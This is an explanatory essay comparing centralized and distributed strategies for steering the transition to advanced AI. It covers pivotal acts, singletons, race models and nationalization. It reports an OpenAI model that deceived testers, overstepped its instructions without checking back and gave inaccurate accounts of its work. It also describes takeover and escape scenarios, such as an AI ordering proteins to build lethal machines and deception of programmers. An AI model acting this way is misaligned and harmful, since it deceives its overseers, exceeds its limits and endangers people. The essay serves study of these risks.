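# Centralized versus distributed strategies for steering the transition to advanced AI

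## The choice between centralized and distributed strategies

Advanced AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. AI that matches them is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI that far exceeds them is called superintelligence. People who plan for the arrival of advanced AI disagree about who should steer the transition. Under a centralized strategy, one small group or body has the authority to take the decisive steps. Under a distributed strategy, many independent actors, such as governments, companies and public bodies, each take some of the steps and can check one another. The choice between them is a question of macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale choices most affect humanity's long-term future.

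If tests show partway through training that a powerful model lies to its testers, someone must decide whether to stop the training. In a fully centralized world, the head of the only project decides, perhaps with a governing board, and no other developer exists to carry on. In a distributed world, the developer's managers can stop the run, an outside evaluator can publish a warning, a regulator can forbid the release, and a foreign government can object. But if one company stops, every other company is free to continue unless they have agreed otherwise.

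Two companies made decisions of roughly this kind in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back. Behaviour like this is a warning sign of misalignment, which means an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. (It is only a sign: a model can also overstep because it misread the instruction.)

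Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. No security incident had prompted the delay.

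In both cases one company decided alone, and its decision bound no one else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company that stops alone gives up part of its lead, and someone else may release a similarly dangerous model anyway.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes one remedy, which is to give government the power to stop or discourage a company from deploying a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Several companies would still build AI, but a single authority could refuse a release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's worry about commercial racing but still asks who should set the pace, pointing out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race.

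### Singletons and decisive advantages

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

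The definition would cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. It would even cover a moral code, if the code spread everywhere, people could enforce it, and it coordinated behaviour across the world. A singleton could also contain a wide variety of independent groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Because a singleton is an end state and a centralized strategy is a way of acting, either can occur without the other. Many governments could create a singleton by slow agreement, and a small group could take one decisive step and then hand its power back.

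Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that rival powers may never solve. His main worry is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run places abroad. None of these correctives would exist under a bad singleton. He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

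A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how an AI project might gain one, assuming that its builders can align the AI at all:

1. The first project to build AGI has to choose the rules its AI will follow. By default the project's governing board has the last word on those rules, and so controls the AI.
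2. If AGI speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project reaches superintelligence soon afterwards, far ahead of everyone else.
3. The project can then do things no rival can match, such as automating almost the whole economy, disarming other militaries without bloodshed, or stopping anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. What happens to the rest of the world is now the project's choice, including whether to give power back.

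Forethought calls these examples speculative and also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. Which is closer to the truth depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far one project can sustain it without outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and has far more force, which it can use to take the company over.

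### Four questions inside one word

People who call a plan "centralized" may mean that only a few developers exist, that only a few actors have to agree before a step is taken, that the planners work in secret, or that the change happens through a single act. These features often occur together but don't have to, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

One of four questions in choosing between centralized and distributed strategies is how many developers there are. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) starts from a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so much depends on the safeguards each one adopts. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warns that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". Merging the developers into one would remove that pressure, at least within the merged project. Forethought's *An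 international project to develop AGI* compares its favoured scheme with a US-only government project, regulated private enterprise and a global project under the United Nations. These options differ in who runs the work, and choosing one still leaves the other three questions to answer.

The **number of actors who must agree** can be small when there are many developers, as with a national regulator that can block any company's release, and larger when there is only one developer. The *Forethought series* on an international AGI project includes a plan modelled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the AGI project from day to day, and partner countries would have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. Whether such a project counts as centralized depends on which decisions the partners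 can influence.

The effect of a distributed strategy also depends on which decisions require agreement. In an open market, each company can train a model without anyone else's consent, so stopping all training requires every company to agree. If every member of a coalition can veto new training runs, one member can stop a run, and going ahead requires unanimous consent. Both arrangements are distributed, but people who fear reckless training have more reason to favor the veto than people who fear stagnation.

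The number of people in charge of a plan doesn't determine whether it is secret or public. The United States government ran the Manhattan Project in secret and the Apollo programme in public, with missions shown on live television. A public plan can also keep its technology secure. Anthropic's policy proposal would have developers protect their model weights and training infrastructure from thieves, including states, while publishing an outline of their security programme and giving a designated agency the details on request. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists better information security as a possible benefit of government involvement, which is compatible with an openly debated charter. A plan whose existence is secret is harder to justify, because outsiders can't object to something they haven't heard of.

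Some strategists hope for a pivotal act, one large action that ends the danger of anyone building an uncontrolled superintelligence. Others expect to end it through many smaller actions by many institutions. Bostrom's account of how a singleton might form allows for both. One agency could make a technological breakthrough and use it to keep others from catching up, or support for a singleton could grow gradually as coordination problems become more pressing. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, both grew out of world wars.

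The four do constrain one another somewhat. Every additional actor whose consent a plan needs is another actor who has to know about it, so broad agreement and secrecy sit badly together. A single act against the wishes of powerful rivals probably needs secrecy, since rivals with warning could prevent it. Five familiar arrangements fall out roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Developers | Who must agree before a step | Secret or public | One act or many |
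| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret laboratory team | One team, with rivals it hopes to outrun | The team's leaders | Secret | Usually one |
| National project | One in the country, perhaps others abroad | The government that runs it | Work mostly secret, existence often public | Either |
| International project | One shared project, if members close their own | The lead state on daily matters, partners on listed decisions | Charter public, technical work secret | Mostly many |
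| Treaty among states | As many as the treaty allows | Each state before it is bound | Public terms, with some confidential inspection | Many |
| Open market | Many | Each company for its own models | Products public, methods often secret | Many |

The entries describe typical versions, and the national project is the hardest to classify. A government could use one to build AI slowly under public rules, or to win a decisive strategic advantage before anyone abroad could respond. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes plans for both rivalry and restraint. A geopolitics division would track adversaries' progress and prepare for military threats, while another team would develop ways to verify international agreements that limit AI. The geopolitics division would also plan for power grabs inside the project, which suggests that people within a centralized project may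 still have conflicting aims.

A treaty is hard to classify as centralized or distributed. Each state keeps its own authority, and no one directs the whole. But if every state joined and inspections were good enough to catch any violation, the treaty could come close to Bostrom's singleton, since no one could build a forbidden system anywhere. How much power it concentrated would depend on who ran the inspections and who could change the terms.

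Actual proposals often span several rows. Amodei's September plan calls for companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access, for democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together with industry, and for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The plan would leave many developers in place, give different actors a say at different levels, and proceed publicly in many steps. It does not include a general pause, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

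### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

The present arrangement is closest to the open market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Estimates of the gap between the two countries depend on the measure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says China may lag by up to nine months, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap in performance at around 3 percent. These could both be right, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire external auditors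 by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. President Trump called the underlying accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. No one has authority over all the American and Chinese developers, and each of the leading companies can still decide on its own to start a large training run.

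### Where the disagreement lies

The choice between centralized and distributed strategies depends heavily on how large a lead any one project could gain. If competitors stay a few months behind and those months confer little power, a small group can't settle the future by itself, however wise it is. But if an intelligence explosion turns a few months' lead into an overwhelming advantage, somebody may end up able to do so whether or not anyone planned for it.

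Even if a group gained control of the transition, it might not know enough to use that control well. The knowledge it would need is spread among engineers, officials and ordinary people in many countries, and some of it is hard to put into words. Some past central plans were disasters and others were triumphs, so the useful evidence is about what kind of task each planner faced. Arrangements with many centres of authority also have a mixed record.

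Shared catastrophes are also a problem for distributed strategies. If one developer can release something that kills people everywhere, the caution of the others offers little protection. It is an open question whether independent actors can watch and restrain one another well enough to prevent this, or whether someone must have the power to stop any of them.

Whoever held that power would also need to be checked. Courts, elections, rival agencies and the threat of resignation restrain governments and companies today, but they all rely on people whose cooperation the powerful need. A group whose AI could do most of the work of an economy and an army might need very few people to cooperate, so these checks could restrain it less.

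## The case for decisive action by a small group

The best-known argument for letting one small group act for everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and that several groups will soon be able to build one. He concludes that the first group with a powerful AI it can control has to use it to stop the others. Some critics accept the danger but reject this conclusion.

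### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky first claims that AI will not level off at human ability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He thinks an AI far above human level could gain physical power using only an internet connection. In his usual example, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into microscopic machines that can kill everyone at once. This route is speculative, but the argument depends only on there being some route that people couldn't block in time.

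Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure to align a sufficiently powerful AI. Alignment therefore has to work on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level where a misaligned one could kill everyone. Tests on weaker models are of limited help because some problems may appear only in more capable ones. His main example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. That problem has appeared early enough to study, as the deception in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

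He would consider it a success if a powerful AGI did the job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky argues that choosing not to build dangerously powerful AI would not solve the problem, because chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors will become able to build it. In 2022 he estimated that five more actors would reach that level within two years of the first. If all the big companies held back together, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He also thought persuasion would fail if even one developer refused, and pointed to Facebook's AI lab, whose leaders he said openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

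Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, adds that careful projects will be much slower than careless ones. Safety work takes time, and a reckless competitor can skip it. A careful group can build advanced AI first only if it starts with a lead, and it has to use that lead to make its AI safe.

A weak and harmless AI doesn't help, on this view, because it leaves everyone else free to build a strong one. The group needs an AI that can do something drastic. Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI). He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required, since he expects any real candidate to be too shocking for polite discussion. He also argues that no weak act would be enough, because the ability to prevent every other AGI in the world would itself make an AI dangerous.

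The argument gives a group a reason to use a very powerful AI only if the group can control it, and most of *AGI Ruin* is about why no group is on course to have that control. Yudkowsky has since campaigned to stop anyone from building such systems, which fits the argument's premises at least as well as using one does.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Because "pivotal act" sounds as if it could cover anything important, the people who coined it made it a "guarded" term, which they ask others not to stretch. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* repeats the original definition of pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

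The strict definition of "pivotal" is meant to guard against motivated reasoning. Suppose a funder offers grants for preventing extinction by AI, and a researcher would rather write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic cars. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile and therefore more likely to race. Even if every link held, the paper would barely reduce the danger. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace comes up, with a red ace standing for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a fatal one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be well worth doing but too small a change to count.

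The definition doesn't mention force. If an AI could copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, each would do about 27 years of thinking per day. That might be enough to solve alignment before anyone else built an AGI, without destroying anyone's hardware. But burning the world's chips would not meet the definition if it gained only a few years and nobody had a plan for using that time.

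Critics of the term "pivotal act" say it pushes people towards heroic single moves. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, and no single layer would count as pivotal. The critics seem right about most complex systems. But a planner who relies on many small improvements still has to explain how together they would end the danger, and the guarded definition is useful because it makes that explanation a requirement.

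### What the intention does before the act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI is built, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force, whether by hacking them, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening any of these.

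His main objection is that a plan like this does harm years before anyone can carry it out. The company has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members start to distrust each other too, since any new colleague with conventional opinions might betray the plan. Once the team has a powerful tool, it will feel pressure to use the tool before competitors can defend themselves. Staff who leave will tell other companies about the plan, and the leaders of those companies will then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety. Burning other people's chips would also violate state borders, so a government that suspected the plan would have grounds to act against the company first.

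The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models part of this as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. If neither races, both get 0. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both. A developer gets *u*₁ for building the first friendly AI and a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the other builds it. In the first version of the model, the winner can immediately control all other AI development, so the world runs the risk of catastrophe only once.

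Say your rival is already racing. If you stay out, you can expect (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p*. If you join, the risk of catastrophe stays the same and you have an even chance of being the winner, so you can expect (1 − *p*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p*, which is always more. Now suppose that the winner can't stop the loser. Your project then adds a second gamble, and both have to go well. With *p* = 0.3, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0.5, the best reply changes:

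| If your rival is racing | You stay out | You join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The winner can stop all other projects | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Both projects run to the end | 0.05 | −0.14 |

So a believable plan to shut everyone else down can remove a competitor's reason for holding back. In this example the world still takes the risk only once, so the extra racing isn't dangerous unless the racers skip safety work to be first, which Critch expects them to do.

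### A pivot through many institutions

Critch thinks companies have a better option than force. Before anyone reaches AGI, a leading company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He does think humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan it.

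Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), gives an example he calls an AI immune system. In it, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters stands ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. Critch argues that the process is safer, because the world changes piece by piece, and easier, because nobody has to hide a plan to transform the world alone. He doesn't predict that it will succeed.

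Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Other readers pointed out that software able to recognize a rogue AI would have to be complex and take in data from hostile machines, so a capable AI could probably hack it. And if the system wrongly fired at a data centre in another country, that country might mistake it for a missile attack.

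Critch had asked readers to assume the example would work, so these objections don't refute the general idea. They do show that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't settle the hard question of who, or what rule, decides when the emitters fire. A system strong enough to stop every rogue AI would also be strong enough to frighten people, no matter who built it.

Bensinger's complaint is mostly about speed. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless someone intervenes. In that situation, he argues, every additional actor and committee slows the project that is trying hardest to be safe and gives it a reason to cut corners. He distinguishes a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, when the US Food and Drug Administration restricted COVID-19 tests early in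 the pandemic, it reduced the harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage did much more harm. He also thinks long plans with many participants make mistakes harder to spot.

He is happy to slow down AI research in general, but objects to slowing the careful project while it is aligning and deploying its AGI. This argument assumes that the project really is the careful one, which its leaders are poorly placed to judge. Several companies could each sincerely believe that they are the careful one, and the one that acts may be the one with the worst judgement (the unilateralist's curse).

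Bensinger would choose a process over a single act if the process turned out to be the likeliest way to succeed, and he welcomes Critch's idea as an addition to the options. He opposes making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought about it beforehand. In his favoured example, which is fairly gentle, thousands of fast software copies of the best thinkers keep watch on AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens. But copying a human brain may take years of experiments that an early AGI wouldn't have time for.

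Defenders of the concept also point out that a pivotal act need not be unilateral. An international moratorium would qualify if it lasted until researchers had solved alignment, and governments could use AI to enforce it. Opponents reply that even one government is unlikely to agree to use superhuman enforcement tools, let alone several, so in practice the act would surprise most of the world.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far people expect institutions to respond to evidence. One reader told Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and that people who favour pivotal acts would mostly drop the idea if they thought the United Nations could be persuaded. In 2022 there was little evidence of how institutions would respond. Governments have since begun to address advanced AI, as the voluntary White House commitments on safety teams and auditors show, but those commitments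 fall far short of a power to stop every dangerous project.

### The cost of working in secret

A group that plans to overpower its rivals has little choice but to hide the plan from them, and secrecy makes its technical task harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something more powerful, because the company will fear a public backlash and worry that competitors would race faster. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

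Kokotajlo imagines some of the questions an advanced AI's owners would face. They might have to decide whether the AI is only pretending to have the goals they gave it, and whether to retrain it so that they can read its thoughts, even if that takes a lot of time and makes it weaker. They would be in a hurry and would have their own past decisions to defend. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that its owners believe is aligned. If they did succeed in aligning it, they could ask it to help them take over the government.

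Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by encouraging competitors. He changed his mind because he came to believe that they were already racing about as hard as they could and that China's government would find out anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants companies to report the scores of their best internal models, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and publish the reasons they think their AI is safe, but not to publish model weights. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem, although the same few people would still make the decisions.

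This problem is especially serious for Yudkowsky's small group. If alignment has to work on the first critical try, the group needs as many competent critics as it can find before then. But each critic could leak information, and people who know how capable the AI is can guess what it might be for. The group could publish its alignment research and keep its strategy secret, but outsiders would then be checking the AI without knowing about the most dangerous task it would perform.

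### How large a lead anyone has

The argument for a pivotal act depends on the leading group having a lead that is neither too long nor too short. A group five years ahead of its nearest competitor has time to consult governments and let others check its work. If the lead is only two weeks, the group has no time to make its AI safe, and the two competitors may soon be able to attempt pivotal acts against each other. Evidence that leads are small therefore suggests that the danger is more urgent and that one group is less likely to solve it safely.

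Some of the best recent evidence comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that an internal model had refuted it, and Anthropic released its own refutation within two days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the model can't have copied OpenAI's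 published proof.

So at least two companies had models in the same month that could overturn a central assumption of the field. This makes it unlikely that either had a long lead in mathematical research, and it fits Amodei's remark that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But two models can solve the same problem and still have very different abilities. The dates also depend on when somebody set a model to work. One company's model might have been capable of the proof in July but never have been given the problem. A tie on one problem is also weak evidence of equal breadth. OpenAI had released 712 papers on 6 October, by Fortnow's count, and matching one famous result is easier than matching all of them.

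Near-simultaneous results can also come from people talking to each other. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The work began on 1 September and took about 10,000 AI agents some 88 hours, The Next Web reported. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related equations for almost a year in a personal collaboration, using both companies' models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Simon Willison's account of the dispute, they then heard that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had solved "a major open problem". When they contacted OpenAI, they learned that a team there was taking a similar approach to a related problem.

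The sequence doesn't prove that the rumour prompted OpenAI to start work. But knowing that a problem has become solvable is valuable to a company that can put 10,000 agents on it. A secret project would have trouble keeping that kind of knowledge secret, so its lead could shrink even if no one stole its files.

Outsiders can see very little of companies' unreleased models. On 21 October, in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow judged Claude "maybe not as good at proving theorems" as OpenAI's unreleased model. By then Anthropic's internal model had found its algorithm. He may well have been right about the Claude he could use, and a rival company has the same difficulty, since it compares its own hidden models with other companies' public ones. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that frontier capabilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears of them. That delay is as long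 as the leads in question, so a company could plan a pivotal act believing it was half a year ahead when it was behind.

Mathematical results are also weak evidence of the kind of power a pivotal act needs. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could hold such an input, so the discovery gives its owner no practical advantage. To judge whether a group is approaching a decisive lead, it would help more to know how much its AI is speeding up its research and whether competitors could still catch up. Two evenly matched companies could be far apart within months if only one has an AI that can rapidly improve its successors.

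## The case for a single government or international project

A government can merge competing AI developers into one project, whereas a private group that wants to stop its rivals has to get ahead of them and then overpower them. A government can also guard data centres with soldiers, make suppliers fill its orders first, and sign agreements with other governments. Supporters of a single national or international project think these powers could give developers time to stop and check their work, which competing companies lack.

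### A project run by one government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He presented it mainly as a forecast. He expected AI to start automating AI research within a few years. He also thought that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence.

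Much of his argument was about security. He thought companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms and model weights, erasing the American lead. He wanted that lead for safety as well as victory, since a country a year or two ahead could use some months of it to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion. He also thought that superintelligence would decide wars, so it belonged under a military chain of command rather than a chief executive. In his account, the companies would survive, roughly as defence contractors do, while a few hundred of their best researchers moved to a secure site.

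In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It called for long-term federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. Despite the name, the program did not require the companies to merge, so Congress could have followed the recommendation by paying several competitors to go faster. That would have supported the race with China that Aschenbrenner wanted, but would not have provided the slack he wanted at the end of it.

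No such project exists yet, and AI companies are still separate. But early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

### Public ownership

A second group of supporters cares less about China than about who owns the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take half the stock of the major AI companies and hold it in a sovereign wealth fund, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) makes a case for going further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) points out that the founders of both companies promised to be more responsible than the corporations they feared, and argues that market incentives then co-opted each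 company in turn. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The angriest argument for nationalization is journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release in advance doesn't excuse smaller harms afterwards. But it is reasonable to worry about a company helping to choose the threshold for its own regulation.

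Ackerman also complains that people outside the companies can't tell whether those inside are building "an extinction machine" or inflating their share prices with scary stories. This is true, and it is a good argument for inspectors but a weaker one for government ownership, because a government that owned the companies could keep the public just as ignorant and use national security as its excuse.

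Adam Thierer attacked an earlier round of these proposals in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He was responding to Senator Sanders and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed public stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump hinted that he liked the idea, while his former AI adviser David Sacks warned against it, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Thierer thinks that if the government owns AI companies, officials will end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive, and companies will then put their effort into pleasing politicians.

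Thierer has some good examples. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. Thierer's greatest fear is about speech, because an official who can keep a steel plant open could also pressure an AI company to change its chatbot's answers.

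Most of this is evidence that government control slows innovation and directs it towards political goals. Someone who wants AI to go slower won't mind the slowdown much. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, but he says little about what should happen if one company's model could cause a catastrophe. Supporters of a safety project should still worry about the U.S. Steel example, because a government that won't let a steel company close one plant may find it hard to halt a training run that many jobs and a president's reputation depend on.

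Owning the companies is also different from merging them. If the government held half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, there would still be two developers, and they might still race.

### How competition could raise the risk

Nearly every argument for a single project assumes that competition makes developers careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

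In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity between teams, from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

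Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. So when µ is large, skill usually decides the race, and teams gain little by dropping precautions.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

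*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but it has to keep the second team from overtaking it. Let *s* be the leader's safety level and Δ its lead in capability over the second team. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So it does better by overtaking whenever *se* is greater than Δ, and the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e* to stay in front. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

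There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

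Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues don't think this is much use in practice, because anyone who split a team would have to make the halves forget what they knew about each other. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

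Surprisingly, in the model, the outcome is always safest when no team knows how capable any team is, because a leader who can't see a close rival has less reason to panic. This is a problem for people like Kokotajlo, who want companies to report how capable their best internal AI systems are. But the model omits the main reasons people give for wanting this information, which are that outside researchers could find faults in the leader's AI and that teams could agree to stop at some level of capability.

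In the model, a single team takes every precaution because it has no competitors, and complete precautions reduce the risk to zero. This is the purest form of the argument for one project, but it depends on two assumptions that don't hold. Nobody knows what precautions would make a superintelligence completely safe, and a Western project would still be competing with China.

Lower enmity between teams helps even when their number stays the same. This might be the best argument for public stakes in several companies. If managers cared about the return to a shared owner, they would lose less if a competitor succeeded. But managers might still care mostly about their own company.

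### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 despite having close competitors, whereas a simple reading of the race model predicts that it would have cut corners. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

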